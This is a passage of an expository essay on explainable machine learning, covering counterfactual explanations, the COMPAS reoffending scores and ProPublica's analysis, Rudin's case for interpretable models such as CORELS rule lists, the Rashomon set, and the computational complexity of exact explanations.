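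These advantages are real, but some are smaller than they first appear. The applicant receives an explanation "without opening the black box," but Wachter and colleagues produced it with Adam, a standard training algorithm that relies on calculating from the model's weights how the output responds to small changes in the input. A bank can do this with its own model, but an outsider usually has to use slower methods, entering altered cases and reading the outputs. Unlimited queries also threaten secrecy because, as Huang and Grote note, someone with enough answers may be able to reconstruct the model or infer private data.

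A search for counterfactuals that doesn't use the training data can also return inputs where the model's output is an accident of training. A model gives an output for any input, including combinations of features that no real person has ever had. For example, a credit model might approve people with low incomes and eleven credit cards only because its training data included no such people, and the search could return that combination as the nearest approval.

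Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, measured how often this can happen. They count a counterfactual as supported by data if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model's output stays the same along the path. Unsupported counterfactuals, which they call "unjustified", sit in isolated pockets. The term does not imply that the decision was wrong. To find the pockets, they drew many random points around each case they wanted to explain, going out as far as the nearest correctly classified training case with the other output, and checked which points they could link to training data in small steps.

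Unsupported counterfactuals are common, but how often search methods return them varies a lot between datasets. On a dataset of reoffending records, 81 percent of cases had at least one unsupported counterfactual nearby, and on average about 27 percent of the nearby counterfactuals were unsupported. The lowest share of cases with one nearby was 29 percent, in a test on housing data with a different type of model. Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing search methods on the cases where the risk of an unsupported counterfactual was high. On the reoffending data, 94 to 98 percent of the counterfactuals these methods found were supported, compared with only 63 to 70 percent on a small dataset of iris flowers.

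An unsupported counterfactual is still faithful, since the model really would give the other output, but relying on it is risky. An applicant who took out eleven credit cards might get the loan, or might find that the bank had retrained its model and the pocket of approvals was gone. Laugel and colleagues conclude that checking for support seems to require the training data, which people who explain a model from outside often don't have. Simple models such as logistic regression have no such pockets.

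### Does it meet the demand for explicability?

Floridi and colleagues defined explicability as answering how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. A defender of post hoc explanation can argue that people rarely want these answers for their own sake. They want to make sense of a decision, challenge it if it is wrong and do better next time. If a counterfactual lets them do all of that, it has served the principle's purpose, and they don't need to know how the model works inside. Wachter and colleagues say of their three aims that "none hinge on explaining the internal logic" of the system. The EU's highest court has since mentioned explanations of this kind in a case about a refused phone contract.

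The case for counterfactual explanations is stronger for intelligibility than for accountability. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk objects that they explain a refusal by facts about the applicant and so do little to hold anyone else to account. An applicant can learn that a missed payment was decisive without learning who gave missed payments that much weight.

Defenders can reply that nobody could reasonably ask for more. They have supported this by comparing models with human decision-makers, ordinary conversation and science.

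#### People also explain themselves afterwards

A loan officer who turns someone down can give reasons, but nobody checks whether they match what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues (2018) argue, as Esposito reports, that people apply a double standard. They require algorithms to reveal the process that led to a conclusion, but they accept descriptions and rationalisations from humans that leave the mind as obscure as before. If we accept an after-the-fact explanation from the loan officer, we should also accept one from the bank's computer.

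Adams replies that human decisions can also be explained by their social setting. A doctor on admissions duty has certain training, follows the hospital's guidelines and answers to colleagues. Anyone can examine these and learn a good deal about why the doctor admits some patients and not others, without access to the doctor's thoughts. Adams argues that a critic who insists that only the doctor's own reasons count would just be imposing a new double standard, which the critic would have to defend.

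The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because models have a social setting too. In Adams's own pneumonia example, the hospital's habit of sending asthmatics to intensive care led the model to rate them as low-risk. But someone had to find the pattern in the model before looking for its cause in the hospital, whereas people can read a doctor's guidelines in advance. Pamuk adds that people can argue their case in person with a human official, and that a human's conditions are more likely to make sense to them.

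The comparison with humans may support a stricter standard for models. Oh (2024) notes in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that experts often can't access all of their own reasoning, while researchers can examine an AI system's internal states systematically. A bank can also run the same applicant through its model a thousand times with one fact changed, but it can't do this with a loan officer, because the officer would remember the first interview. If a better check is available for models and takes little effort, it is reasonable to ask for it, even though nobody asks it of people.

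#### Explanation as communication

Esposito, a sociologist, questions the assumption that explaining a system means making it transparent. A system is transparent if people with enough skill can see what it does. It is explainable if it can give people accounts they can use, even if its inner workings stay hidden.

This view draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners build their own understanding from what a speaker offers and never receive the speaker's thought itself. When something is unclear, the listener asks why, and the speaker rephrases the explanation to fit the question. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further. Esposito thinks post hoc methods do the same for machines. They give different users different explanations, and Esposito expects that these will usually contain different information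 from what the machine used.

This describes well what a refused applicant needs from a letter, but people can also respond, object and carry on after a false explanation. If the bank blamed the refusal on income, the applicant with the missed payment would understand perfectly and could ask for a raise, but the raise wouldn't help. Esposito accepts that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee good results and leaves that problem to research on responsible AI. But the applicant will act on the explanation, so the question of whether it is true of the model can't be left to later research. Counterfactuals are at least simple to check, by entering the altered applicant's details into the model and seeing whether the output changes.

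#### Simplified models in science

Oh argues that post hoc explanations can give real understanding even though they only approximate the model. Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prefer models that people can read directly, but Oh replies that science has always used deliberate simplifications. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The law still explains how gases behave when those details don't matter, but it misleads when they do. By the same reasoning, leaving income out of the refused applicant's explanation is harmless as long as their income stays high.

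Oh sets two conditions. Users must know where the explanation departs from the truth ("bounded factivity"), and they must connect it to knowledge of the subject and test it against evidence ("mediated understanding"). Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who trained models on images of pancreas tissue and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. The best model relied less on insulin-producing beta cells, the focus of most earlier research, than on other hormone-producing cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the tissue and found that clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

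The last step makes this example convincing. The explanation only suggested where to look, and the measurements would have exposed it if it had been wrong. Borrowers can't check an explanation this way, because they can't measure whether people like them repay their loans, and they seldom know where the explanation departs from the model. Oh recognises part of this, limiting the defence to accessible models used in science and setting aside company secrets and ethical questions. The consequences of a flawed model also differ. Oh counts a flawed pattern in a model as useful knowledge because researchers learn from it, but the asthmatic patient sent home because of such a pattern is harmed by it.

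### Who chooses the counterfactual

Supporters of counterfactual explanations say they give people power over their own lives. Someone who knows what would change a decision can plan, and no longer depends on the whims of an opaque bureaucracy. Pamuk, a political theorist, agrees that a correct counterfactual lets people achieve things they otherwise couldn't, but she objects that it also gives the state, and those who design and run the system, power over the people who receive it.

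Her argument depends on how the advice is selected. There are usually many ways to reverse a decision, and most methods offer only one or a few. If officials choose according to what they think is best for the person, they are being paternalistic. If they choose the smallest change, or pick at random, they don't give the person's interests proper weight. Either way, the recipient has too little information to judge the advice and can only accept or reject it.

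Pamuk imagines a child protection agency that adds counterfactuals to the risk scores some American agencies already use. It might tell parents that they could keep their child if they stopped drinking, got mental health treatment or moved house. Parents would have little choice but to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. Their compliance would also fit the algorithm's patterns and make its predictions more accurate, which would make the system harder to reform. (Publishing technical details of the model is no cure in her view, because the public would then depend on AI experts to interpret them.)

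The objection is strongest when the stakes are high and people can't go elsewhere, as when a parent is dealing with a child protection agency. A borrower can at least try another bank. The objection weakens as people see more of the options, and Pamuk accepts that a complete set of counterfactuals need not be a problem. The refused applicant could easily receive both of their counterfactuals, but with 30 features the full list would be far too long to read, so somebody would still have to choose which ones to show.

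### Changing the next decision or challenging the last one

Huang and Grote find that what a counterfactual must contain to be useful depends on its purpose. Besides justification, which for them concerns the use of the model as a whole, they distinguish recourse and contestability. Recourse is what the affected person can do to get a different decision later. Contestability means having information that gives a person grounds to demand that someone revoke or review a decision already made. This information only has to show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, not prove the decision wrong.

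Counterfactuals suit recourse best. Recourse assumes that the applicant and the bank cooperate, that both accept the original decision as sound, and that the applicant just wants to know what to work on. Useful recourse has to concern things people can change, so "if you were three years younger" is no help. Even a sensible target may not be enough, since it doesn't include how to reach it or what else will change in the process. Huang and Grote cite Karimi and colleagues, who propose recommending actions instead, using a causal model of how the features affect each other. That would help with the part-time worker's problem, but it requires the kind of model that Wachter and colleagues thought too hard to build.

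Someone who contests a decision suspects a mistake, which the organisation may prefer they not find. The person also needs different counterfactuals, because the features that shouldn't have counted, such as race, sex or age, are mostly ones people can't change. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. An algorithm that looks for the smallest change would report only the experience, and Kenji would spend another year gaining it without knowing he had grounds for a complaint. Organisations could also deliberately choose true counterfactuals that keep them out of trouble. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

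The number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of relevant features. A woman who isn't white might still be rejected if she were a white woman or a man who isn't white, yet accepted if she were a white man. Testing each feature alone would miss this. With three suspect yes/no features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Discrimination is also the ground of complaint that counterfactuals serve best. Huang and Grote discuss two others:

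- **The general pattern doesn't fit the person.** A hospital's model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that it wouldn't have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a case, provided he knows enough about iron, fatigue and his own illness to see it.
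- **The data are wrong.** A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts. She would spot the error if she received the counterfactual about her ratio of debt to income, but nothing guarantees that she will get that one.

On the second case, Huang and Grote disagree with Wachter and colleagues, who had presented error-checking as a strength of counterfactuals. They propose a much simpler alternative, in which the bank shows applicants the data it holds about them and asks whether the data are correct. That would catch the refused applicant's wrongly recorded missed payment whichever counterfactual the bank chose to send, and it needs no explanation of the model.

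For the other cases, Huang and Grote propose letting applicants submit a limited number of altered versions of their own details to see what the model does with each. The organisation would then no longer choose which counterfactuals people see, which also answers part of Pamuk's objection. But people may not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring, and Huang and Grote suggest that he might not have realised his condition was relevant to the tests. They therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge to help people choose their questions. Because the number of questions must be limited to protect privacy and the case workers cost money, they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap solution that works on its own.

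## Predicting reoffending and the case for models that can be read in advance

In American criminal courts, defendants have received scores from a formula that neither they nor the judge could inspect, whereas a bank can run a refused applicant through its model again. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. It uses the answers to 137 questions, some from the defendant and some from criminal records, to produce risk scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and Wisconsin used them at every step from sentencing to parole.

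*Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, describes a Wisconsin man convicted of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in the county jail, and the defence had agreed. The judge saw the man's high COMPAS score for future violence, overturned the deal and imposed two years in prison. At a later hearing, one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the term to 18 months and said this would probably have been the sentence without the score.

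### What ProPublica inferred from outside

ProPublica obtained the risk scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score.

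The reporters also tested whether age and criminal record could account for the difference. Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, so they fitted their own model to its scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the model, a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The model estimates the chance of a medium or high score from race, age, sex, earlier offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend.

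The weight for being Black was 0.477. For a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no earlier or later offences, the formula gives a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score. For an otherwise identical Black man it gives 25.9 percent, which is 45 percent higher. ProPublica reported the 45 percent figure as the effect of race with the other factors held constant, but the size of the increase depends on what those factors are. If both men have five earlier offences, the Black man's chance is only 26 percent higher.

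ProPublica had in effect produced a global post hoc explanation of COMPAS without being able to query it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a formula can imitate a model's scores without using the same features. The COMPAS questionnaire doesn't ask about race, but race is correlated with age and criminal history in the Broward data, so a formula that includes race may predict the scores well even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Rudin would call such a formula a summary of the predictions and reserve "explanation" for an account of how the model computes them.

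Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's documentation describes a score that falls in a straight line with age. The researchers checked this using the lowest scores at each age, which mostly belonged to people with no criminal history and so should have depended on little besides age. These scores fell along a curve instead, steeply for the young and more gradually at older ages. The researchers subtracted this curve from everyone's score and trained several models to predict the remainder, with and without race as a feature. Including race lowered the typical error of the most accurate model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

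Their criticism is partly wrong, because it faults ProPublica for assuming a linear effect of age when the published regression sorts age into three bands. But the bands are coarse. ProPublica treated ages 25 to 45 as a single band, and on the reconstructed curve the score falls about twice as much across that band as it does between 18 and 25. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average than the others, the weight for race would have included some of the effect of age.

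The reconstruction also has a large gap, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. So neither analysis establishes how COMPAS treats race, and Northpointe could have settled the matter by publishing the formula. The difference in error rates is better supported, because it comes from comparing scores with outcomes and assumes nothing about the formula. Rudin and colleagues reply that a model using only age would look just as unfair by that measure. Their reply concerns whether the difference is wrong and doesn't dispute that it exists.

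Secrecy also makes individual mistakes hard to correct. If each entry on a 130-entry form has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after an error on his form. He noticed it only afterwards, and couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the error had affected his score. Huang and Grote suggest that organisations show people the data they hold, but this would have exposed the wrong entry without showing its effect. Their other proposal, letting people submit altered versions of their own details, would have helped Rodríguez more.

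### Rudin's argument

COMPAS is an odd example of a black box because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if Northpointe published it. But her argument is meant to cover models that are too complicated to understand as well as those that are only secret.

Rudin starts by observing that an explanation which agreed with the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. In the small loan model, "The bank approves people with high incomes" is correct for seven of the eight possible applicants, but wrong for the refused applicant, the one person asking for an explanation. Even when an explanation is right 90 percent of the time, Rudin notes, the people who receive it can't tell whether theirs is among the 10 percent that are wrong.

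This premise, which also has an information-theoretic version, holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for every true statement about a single decision. For example, "You would have got the loan with a clean payment record" is much simpler than the bank's rule and leaves a lot out, but it contains no error.

Rudin also objects that the most useful counterfactual would name the change that is easiest for the applicant, but only the applicant knows what is easy, and even they may find they were wrong when they try it. She adds that officials need to combine a score with facts that the model never received. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a Broward defendant charged with kidnapping, who had no earlier crimes, got a 1, the lowest risk score. A judge who gets only a score and a few reasons might assume that the charge had been counted, but could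 see that it was missing by reading the formula.

Rudin's next premise is that on structured data, where each feature means something by itself (income, say, or the number of arrests), a complicated model often predicts no better than a simple one. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the black boxes were no more accurate.

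If a black box is no more accurate than an interpretable model and its explanations may be wrong, there is little reason to use it for high-stakes decisions. Rudin concludes that these decisions should rest on interpretable models. She suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, which would at least make them try some.

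### Three rules against 137 questions

Reoffending is the example in which the premise about accuracy looks strongest. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's data to train a rule list, a model made of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this one:

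1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino and colleagues tested such lists by training on nine tenths of the data and predicting the rest, repeating this ten times. The lists, which differed slightly from the one above in their age bands, were right 66.5 percent of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0 percent of the time on the same people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The difference is three or four people out of about 690 in each test, which is small enough to call a tie. Both accuracies are low. Predicting "no arrest" for everybody would have been right 54 percent of the time, since 46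 percent of the defendants reoffended.

The rule list gives an ex ante understanding that no explanation of a single score could. Before any defendant is scored, anyone can see that the list predicts an arrest for every 20-year-old man, including those with no record, and that it predicts no arrest for a man without a record once he turns 21. A judge or defence lawyer may well find that unacceptable and can object in advance.

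A readable model can still be unfair. Even when Angelino and colleagues allowed the algorithm to use race, none of the best lists used it. Yet the lists wrongly predicted arrests for Black defendants much more often than for white ones, in roughly the same pattern as COMPAS. This is probably because the rules depend on age and earlier offences, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and averaged 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. The rule list makes it easier to debate whether a court should detain people on that basis, but it doesn't settle the question.

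### Many models that fit equally well

It may seem surprising that three rules can match 137 questions. Rudin's account of why this happens begins with an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, study the set of all such models, known as the Rashomon set. In symbols, it contains every model f for which

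L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model available and ε is the small loss of accuracy that the developer will put up with.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the geometric version of this argument. It represents each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ. If the set has room for four separate balls of radius δ, each ball must contain a simple model, so the set includes at least four models that are both simple and accurate.

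Noise makes the Rashomon set large. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently because of a new job or a bad week, neither of which is in the data. No model can predict such things, and a model complicated enough to fit them in the training data will do worse on new people. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recounts an example that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), gave Breiman more than twenty years earlier. On one dataset, every model Hoadley fitted with between 27 and 36 features performed the same, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that developers train several very different kinds of model as a rough test. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

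On this argument, an accurate simple model is likely to exist but not guaranteed. The argument assumes that simple models come close to complicated ones, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. A model can also count as "simple" only because its curve is smoother, and a judge might still be unable to read it.

Having so many good models also means that a person's prediction can depend on which one is chosen. In the ten tests on the Broward data, CORELS mostly returned one of two versions of its list, depending on which tenth of the data was left out of training. One version contains an extra rule that predicts an arrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. So only one of the lists predicts that a 24-year-old with two priors will be arrested, and the data give little reason to prefer either list. Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, since experts can choose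 the version that makes most sense to them. For the 24-year-old, that choice may determine whether he goes home before trial. He can read the list, but he would also need to know why the court chose it.

### Why such models are harder to build

A short rule list looks like something a clerk could have written in an afternoon. Finding the best one is a hard search problem. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

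(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. For the Broward data, Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005. With 6,217 people in the training data, a rule therefore had to correct the predictions for about 31 more of them to be worth adding.

Angelino and colleagues had about 122 possible conditions to build rules from. There are around 5 × 10²⁰ ways to arrange ten of these in order, and a computer that checked a billion lists a second would need about 16,000 years. CORELS avoids most of this work by discarding unfinished lists that can't beat the best complete list found so far. Suppose the best complete list scores 0.35, and the three rules in an unfinished list already misclassify 34 percent of the training cases. The unfinished list will score at least 0.34 + 3 × 0.005, or 0.355, because the first matching rule settles each person's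 prediction and later rules can't undo those errors. The algorithm can therefore drop it and every list that begins the same way. On the datasets the team tried, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes.

That is quick, but reaching that speed took specialised mathematics and software, and the problem remains hard in the worst case. Older methods choose one condition at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where five would do. Post hoc methods such as LIME or a search for counterfactuals solve an easier problem, because they don't have to find a short rule that works for everyone. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares interpretable methods and finds that those which actively search for short models take significantly longer to train, a difference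 the paper calls an "interpretability tax".

Readable models also take a good deal of human work. What counts as readable differs between a courtroom and a hospital ward, so somebody who knows the field has to define it and choose features that mean something there. Rudin learned this while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the 1880s. On a fixed version of the data, no algorithm beat another by more than 1 percent. The larger gains came after the power company's engineers read the simple models and pointed out errors in the data and false assumptions behind them. This supports her view that the effort is worthwhile, but the effort was substantial. Many organisations have nobody trained to do this work, and a company that sells predictions has little reason to invent a model simple enough for its customers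 to copy.

### Text, images and the price in accuracy

All this evidence comes from tabular data, in which each feature has a meaning of its own. A single pixel has none, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods but argues that language models have made her alternative unworkable in many fields: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." Rudin herself now says that enormously complicated networks dominate language and computer vision. She attributes this to the lack of noise in the data. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can pick up real patterns.

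For images, Rudin proposes building readable steps into the network. She describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the original network. The comparisons are faithful because the network actually uses them to compute its result, but they explain it only partly. The user can see that the network rated two throats as similar but not which features made them similar, because layers nobody can read compute the similarity.

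Leonelli proposes a similar division for text. A language model would extract facts from a document such as a benefits claim and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts draw up in advance. A claimant could then challenge a particular link between income and eligibility. Leonelli admits that translating language into the diagram's variables is an unsolved problem. The diagram can flag facts that contradict each other, but if the language model misreads a payslip in a way that fits the other facts, the error will go undetected.

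On tabular data, recent results mostly support Rudin, though this depends on which models count as interpretable. *XNNTab* (2025) compared models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of the best black box on three datasets, but on another it scored only 0.36 while the best black box scored 0.97. A decision tree scored 0.93 on that dataset, so much of the gap came from logistic regression's linear form. XNNTab itself, a neural network designed to be readable, was within about 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and 0.06 behind on the seventh.

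*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a large pretrained model for tables so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model was 82.88 percent accurate across 55 datasets, within 0.2 percent of the opaque original. A borrower could in principle see which earlier borrowers counted and how much, but not why the system treats those people as similar, because a neural network still decides which cases lie close together. The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models has nearly closed, but partly through models that reveal less than a rule list does.

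A developer also cannot look up which interpretable method to use. Billa and colleagues tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. Some were reliably better at predicting a number, but no stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two classes, as in approving loans or predicting arrests. For those tasks, a dataset's characteristics did not help to predict which method would do best. A developer therefore has to try several methods to find out whether a good interpretable model exists, as Rudin's proposed reporting rule would require.

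### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Rudin's argument would apply even to a bank that sincerely wanted to explain its decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) add in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the bank may not want to. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as an engineer debugging a model, in which everyone wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides have opposed interests. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination is in an adversarial situation, because the bank gains from an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to challenge.

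Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so a bank in that position can choose among many defensible explanations without lying. It picks the model, the explanation method, the settings and the comparison data, and an outside expert would struggle to call any of these choices wrong. On a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one type of model also worked for another that had made the same decision.

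The recipient can't trust an explanation just because it looks sensible. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on breast cancer data, reaching 96 percent accuracy, then retrained it on random labels, which gave it nothing to learn. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. Researchers have also built biased classifiers whose post hoc explanations make them look unbiased.

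To check that the bank's explanations have anything to do with the model, an independent examiner must be able to query it. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups.

That is good advice for finding a pattern of discrimination. It helps less when one applicant's file wrongly records a missed payment, because a comparison between groups would not reveal the error and the applicant needs to know which fact to check. An examiner could still generate counterfactuals for that applicant, and Bordt and colleagues do not object to this as long as the examiner, not the bank, chooses the method.

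They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when the two sides have opposing interests. A bank that publishes its rule can no longer choose which reasons to show each applicant, but if dozens of rules are equally accurate, it may still choose the one that suits it best.

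## How much computation an exact explanation takes

An independent examiner with every weight of a bank's model may still be unable to compute the explanation an applicant wants. Some questions about a model can be answered exactly and quickly, but for others every known method takes exponentially long on some models. How long an answer takes depends on the exact question as well as the kind of model, and some questions are hard to answer exactly even for simple models.

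### Five classes of problem

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is the formal version of "tractable". Running a trained model on one applicant is in P.

NP contains yes/no questions where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as "Could this applicant get the loan by changing at most three features?" Finding the changes may take a long search, but a single run of the model can confirm that proposed changes work. coNP contains questions where a "no" can be checked quickly in the same way, such as "Do these two features guarantee a refusal, whatever the others are?" One approved applicant with those two features shows that they don't.

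The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ, includes problems that combine searching for a candidate with checking that it has no exceptions. An example is whether some set of at most five features guarantees the refusal. Checking even one proposed set means ruling out every possible exception, which is a coNP problem. #P ("sharp P") contains counting problems, such as how many possible applicants with a missed payment the model would approve.

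A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would give fast methods for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true. All the hardness results below assume that these classes differ, as nearly all computer scientists believe.

### Three questions about one refusal

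*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares kinds of model by how hard it is to answer three questions about their decisions. The first is how many features, at minimum, someone would have to change to flip the output. The second is which smallest set of the applicant's feature values fixes the output whatever the other features are, which is called the smallest sufficient reason. The third is how many of the possible applicants who share certain feature values the model approves.

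The small loan model approves people who have a high income and either a clean record or an old account. It refused an applicant with a high income, a missed payment and a new account. Changing either the record or the account would be enough to get this applicant approved. The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal has two parts, the missed payment and the new account, which together guarantee a refusal at any income. Neither part guarantees it alone. For example, if we fix only the missed payment, four applicants are possible, and the model approves the one with a high income and an old account.

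Unlike a counterfactual, a sufficient reason gives the applicant a rule that also covers other people. If the rule is that anyone with a missed payment and a new account is denied, a single approved customer with both would prove it false.

Barceló and colleagues worked out the cost of these questions for three kinds of model with yes/no features: decision diagrams, linear models and neural networks. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and in their version no path asks about the same feature twice. The loan rule fits all three kinds. As a tree, it asks about income first, then the record, then the account. As a linear model, it gives two points for a high income and one each for a clean record and an old account, and approves at three points. As a network, with relu(z) standing for z or zero, whichever is larger, it is

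a = relu(1 − record − account)

b = relu(1 − a)

approve = relu(income + b − 1)

Here a is 1 only when the record is bad and the account is new, and b is the opposite of a. The last line gives 1 only when income and b are both 1.

The results, with a fourth question about checking a reason that someone has already proposed, are:

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
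| Smallest change that flips the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions does the model approve? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The entries marked P have simple methods. In a tree, an algorithm can find the smallest change by counting how many answers the applicant would have to change to reach each ending that approves, then taking the lowest count. In a linear model, it can sort the possible changes by how many points they would add and make the largest ones first until the applicant has enough. The refused applicant has two points and needs three, so one change is enough. The same sorted list gives the smallest sufficient reason. The algorithm fixes the features that could have added the most points, one at a time, until even the best values for the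 rest would leave the applicant short. In this example, fixing the record and the account is enough, because no values of the other features can then raise the score above two.

Networks are hard to explain exactly because they can encode any logical formula. Units like the ones above can compute "not", "or" and "and", and Barceló and colleagues show how to build the whole network from the formula in polynomial time. Someone who wants to know whether a formula can ever be true, which is the satisfiability problem, can build its network and enter all zeros. If the output is 1, the formula can be true. If the output is 0, the formula can be true only if some set of changes to the input would flip it. A fast method for finding the smallest such change in every network would therefore solve satisfiability quickly too. Barceló and colleagues' own proof starts from a problem about graphs, and it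 applies even to networks with only a few layers. Other researchers have proved similar results about finding circuits inside networks.

Depth also matters under a finer measure of computational difficulty. Barceló and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, the smallest change to an input that alters the decision is easier to find in networks with 6 layers than in networks with 36.

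### Hard questions about simple models

Two entries in the table are surprising because they involve models usually considered transparent. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's output is NP-complete, and counting the inputs that a linear model approves is #P-complete.

In a decision tree, a set of features guarantees a refusal only if it blocks every path to an approval. It blocks a path if the applicant's value for one of those features fails a test on that path. In the loan tree, one path to approval needs a clean record and the other needs an old account, so the set must include both features. A large tree can have thousands of such paths, and finding the smallest set that blocks them all is a covering problem with no known fast exact method. A longer reason is easy to find, because the answers along the applicant's own path always guarantee the output. For the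 refused applicant, that path includes the high income, which had nothing to do with the refusal.

Counting approvals in a linear model means counting the combinations of weights that stay under a limit, which is a version of the knapsack problem. The count is hard to compute only when the weights have many digits. Suppose 30 features have whole-number weights from 1 to 100. No total can exceed 3,000, so a computer can keep a running count of the ways to reach each total and update it feature by feature. That takes about 90,000 additions, while checking the cases one at a time would mean going through more than a billion. Barceló and colleagues also show that a fast method can approximate the count for linear models to within any chosen percentage, whatever the weights, but that no such method exists for networks under standard assumptions.

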